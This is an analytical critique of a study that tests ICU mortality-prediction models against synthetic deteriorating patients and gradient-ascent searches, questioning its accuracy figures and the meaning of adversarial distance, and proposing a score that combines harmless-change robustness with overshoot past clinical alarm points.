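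That spread may be too wide for some of the tests. The dissertation gives average standard deviations of about 20 breaths per minute and 48 mg/dL of glucose. Faulty entries probably inflate the breathing figure, since it is only 5 among patients who died. With a spread of 20, about a third of the hourly values for a test patient meant to take 8 breaths a minute would be below zero before any correction, and a fifth would be above 24, which the study counts as dangerously fast. A test patient with an average glucose of 40 would be above 70, the usual limit for low glucose, more than a quarter of the time. If the group followed the printed procedure, the tests of slow breathing and low glucose are weaker than they look.

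The labels are also rough. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the cases. For the rest, the group used published ranges and labelled a patient who stayed in a dangerous range as a death. A diastolic pressure below 60 mm Hg counts as dangerous, yet the original readings for three of the five survivors whose records the group altered averaged about 55 to 56.

### Slow breathing, low glucose and other single changes

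The published accuracies include test patients whose altered measurement is normal, and a program that always predicts survival gets all of those right. Each step of the range has one test patient, so the program's score can be calculated from the published limits. The table compares this score with those of the three models.

| Measurement changed | Always predicting survival | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
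|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 13% | 65% | 13% | 59% |
| Temperature | 23% | 59% | 23% | 46% |
| Systolic pressure | 25% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Diastolic pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 11% | 11% | 39% |
| Glucose | about 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

A model that only matches the first column almost certainly raised no alarms. None of the three models responded enough to glucose that was far too low or far too high. Neither LSTM raised an alarm for low oxygen.

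The LSTM scored 65% for breathing rate, but it raised alarms only for fast breathing and missed all the slow rates. Of the 88 dangerous rates, 77 are too fast and 11 are too slow. The fast ones go up to 100 breaths a minute, which no adult could keep up for two days.

Some of these failures depend on the model. The transformer responded more than the LSTM, but it also missed slow breathing and high temperature. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, responded well to most measurements but not to very fast breathing. Adding synthetic deaths to the LSTM's training data did not fix the problem.

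### When several measurements are dangerous

The models ranked differently when six measurements were in their dangerous ranges. The channel-wise LSTM, which did worst when only one measurement changed, was right on 69.3% of cases, compared with 45.7% for the LSTM and 6.2% for logistic regression. All three did better when the values were too low than when they were too high.

Raising all six values lowered the risk predicted by logistic regression in every case. As a measurement increases, the model's predicted risk can only rise or only fall, so it can't assign extra risk to both very low and very high temperatures.

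Some of the other misses depend on the threshold. When all six values were too high, the LSTM's predicted risk rose in about two-thirds of cases but reached the threshold in only 22.5%. A lower threshold would catch more of these test patients but would also cause more false alarms among real patients. It would not help with measurements that hardly affect the predicted risk.

One test patient had a blood pressure of 52/48, a glucose of 22 mg/dL, a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 0.75 and 0.95, while the LSTM predicted 0.084.

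### The 66% of injuries

Pias and colleagues report that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. The figure most likely comes from the coma-scale tests. In Pias's dissertation, both LSTMs were right on 33.3% of these tests, and logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, was right on all of them. The average miss rate across the three models would then be 44%.

The neural networks' predicted risks were also inconsistent. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.58 for a patient who opened their eyes, talked normally and reacted to pain only with an abnormal flexing movement. When the same patient did not move at all, the predicted risk fell to 0.01.

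That second patient would be unusual, because someone who talks normally but can't move is more likely to be paralysed than in a coma. The main coma-scale test uses all 120 combinations of the three responses and counts each one equally, however rare it is. The 66% is therefore calculated from possible combinations, not from the patients in a ward. But in its announcement of the study, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, Virginia Tech claimed that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed.

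### Gradient ascent

The 12 remaining cases come from a search that closely resembles an adversarial attack. It starts from a survivor's record with a low predicted risk and repeatedly updates the chosen measurement:

new value = old value + α × slope of the predicted risk

The step size α is between 0.001 and 0.2, depending on the measurement, and values must stay within the range found in the data. The search changes one measurement in nine of the 12 cases and several together in the other three.

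The group doesn't state a stopping rule, but the results suggest one. They trained the LSTM three times with different random starting weights, and the dissertation gives each copy's final risk. The table shows the highest of the three risks for each starting patient. It also includes two measurements that the study did not use in its nine single-measurement cases.

| Measurement | 48-hour average, before and after | Steps | Highest final risk |
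|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure (mm Hg) | 120 to 95; 125 to 105; 126 to 68 | 54; 35; 170 | 0.22; 0.22; 0.22 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 16 to 28; 17 to 31; 20 to 42 | 82; 138; 218 | 0.22; 0.22; 0.22 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.8 to 36.0; 36.6 to 35.6; 36.8 to 35.4 | 27; 38; 57 | 0.22; 0.23; 0.23 |
| Diastolic pressure (mm Hg) | 53 to 11; 56 to 1; 89 to 4 | 16; 100; 100 | 0.22; 0.10; 0.09 |
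| Oxygen saturation (%) | 69 to 0; 70 to 0; 81 to 0 | 9; 21; 44 | 0.15; 0.03; 0.02 |

In the first three rows, the search apparently stopped as soon as one copy of the LSTM reached the alarm threshold. For diastolic pressure, two searches ended after 100 steps without getting there. For oxygen, all three ran down to zero, where the values could fall no further. (The starting averages for oxygen are oddly low for patients chosen as healthy.)

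Unlike the 2018 search, gradient ascent has no penalty on the size of the change and alters only the measurements the researcher picks, so it doesn't look for the smallest change that flips the label. The two studies also interpret a flip differently. If a fall in blood pressure from 120 to 95 flips the label, Sun and colleagues would count the flip as a sign of susceptibility, while Pias and colleagues count it as correct detection of a danger.

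The detection rates from these cases depend heavily on the copy of the model, the threshold and the cases counted. The paper reports that the LSTM caught five of the nine single-measurement cases, but that result comes from one of three copies. The other two caught one and three. At a threshold of 0.24, the value chosen for the LSTM trained on eICU, none of the copies would have caught any. The nine cases also leave out oxygen and diastolic pressure, where the search mostly failed. With those included, the best copy would have caught six of 15.

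The LSTM detected all three cases with several worsening measurements, logistic regression detected two, and the channel-wise LSTM detected none. The LSTM had an advantage because the search used the LSTM's own gradients to raise its predicted risk.

### What a long adversarial distance can mean

The oxygen results show why a long adversarial distance is hard to interpret. No change in oxygen saturation, even to zero, flipped the LSTM's prediction of survival. The single-measurement tests, which tried every value from 0 to 100, agree with this result, so a weak search does not explain it. Judged by adversarial distance, the prediction looks extremely robust to errors in oxygen readings, but that is because the network barely uses them.

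A long distance can also be justified, because a patient may have so many reassuring results that no single wrong value should change the prediction. Neither the distance alone nor a certified lower bound on it is enough to tell the two explanations apart. A proof that no change in oxygen can flip a prediction of survival would be a reason not to use the model.

Training a model so that it takes a larger change to flip its prediction can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep their prediction when the right answer had changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) attacked classifiers that were proven to keep the same prediction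 when an image changed by less than a set amount. The changes stayed within that limit, but people put the altered images in a different class.

### Two patients with the same distance

Suppose a model predicts survival for two patients, and an attack may change either sodium or oxygen saturation by the same amount in every hour. The sodium scale is 24 mmol/L wide, and the oxygen saturation scale is 40 percentage points wide. The patients differ in their other measurements, which the attack does not change. Doctors want an alarm when oxygen saturation falls to 90%.

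| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 137 mmol/L | 137 mmol/L |
| Oxygen saturation | 99% | 91% |
| Smallest change that flips the prediction | Sodium rises to 141.8 | Oxygen falls to 83% |
| Adversarial distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Distance at which falling oxygen should flip it | 0.225 | 0.025 |

The predictions for Patients A and B have the same distance but opposite faults. Patient A's flips when sodium changes from one normal value to another, which is harmless. Patient B's flips in response to a dangerous change, but only once that change is eight times as large as should be necessary.

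If retraining the model doubled both distances, the score would improve for both patients. Patient A's prediction would stay the same over a wider range of sodium values, which is what the developers want. Patient B's prediction would not change until oxygen had fallen to 75%.

A useful score therefore needs at least two numbers. The first is the size of the smallest harmless change that flips the prediction, and it should be large. The second is how far past the point where doctors want an alarm a dangerous change must go before the prediction flips, and it should be close to zero. For patient B, this overshoot is 0.175, or seven percentage points of oxygen. When a patient is already close to danger, a small change in the dangerous direction should flip a good model's prediction.

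### The medical knowledge this requires

Laboratory error and normal variation within a person are a reasonable guide to how large a harmless change can be. Deciding which changes are dangerous is harder, and a table of limits isn't enough. For example, three of the five survivors were below the diastolic limit of 60 before anyone altered their records. The limits have to depend on the patient's normal values, their other conditions and how long a value lasts.

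The model's purpose also affects how to judge these results. A mortality model is trained on patients who were being treated. If nurses usually correct low glucose within the hour, most patients with a low reading survive it, so a model that barely responds to glucose may predict deaths accurately but would be useless as an alarm. Two days of uncorrected low glucose, as in the test cases, would be rare in the training data. Pias and colleagues accept that this difference partly explains the poor results, but they consider the failures unacceptable in a model for clinical use.

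Doctors may also disagree on how much the risk should rise. For one test patient with a falling temperature, one doctor put the risk of death at 0.90 and the other at 0.40. Both estimates are above the alarm threshold, so the doctors would agree that the label should flip, but they might disagree about how far the temperature has to fall first. A study could ask several doctors to mark the point where the label should flip on the same records, and score the model only where most of them agree.

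The study altered only the records of survivors. Testing predictions of death would require knowing how much a patient has to improve before the model should predict survival.

In his dissertation, Pias builds some of this knowledge into training by penalising a model when its predictions break medical rules. Recall improved by 27% for patients with dangerously high glucose. If the rules use the same limits as the test cases, part of that gain comes from training the model on the limits it is tested against, and the model would also need testing on real patients with high glucose whose outcomes are known.
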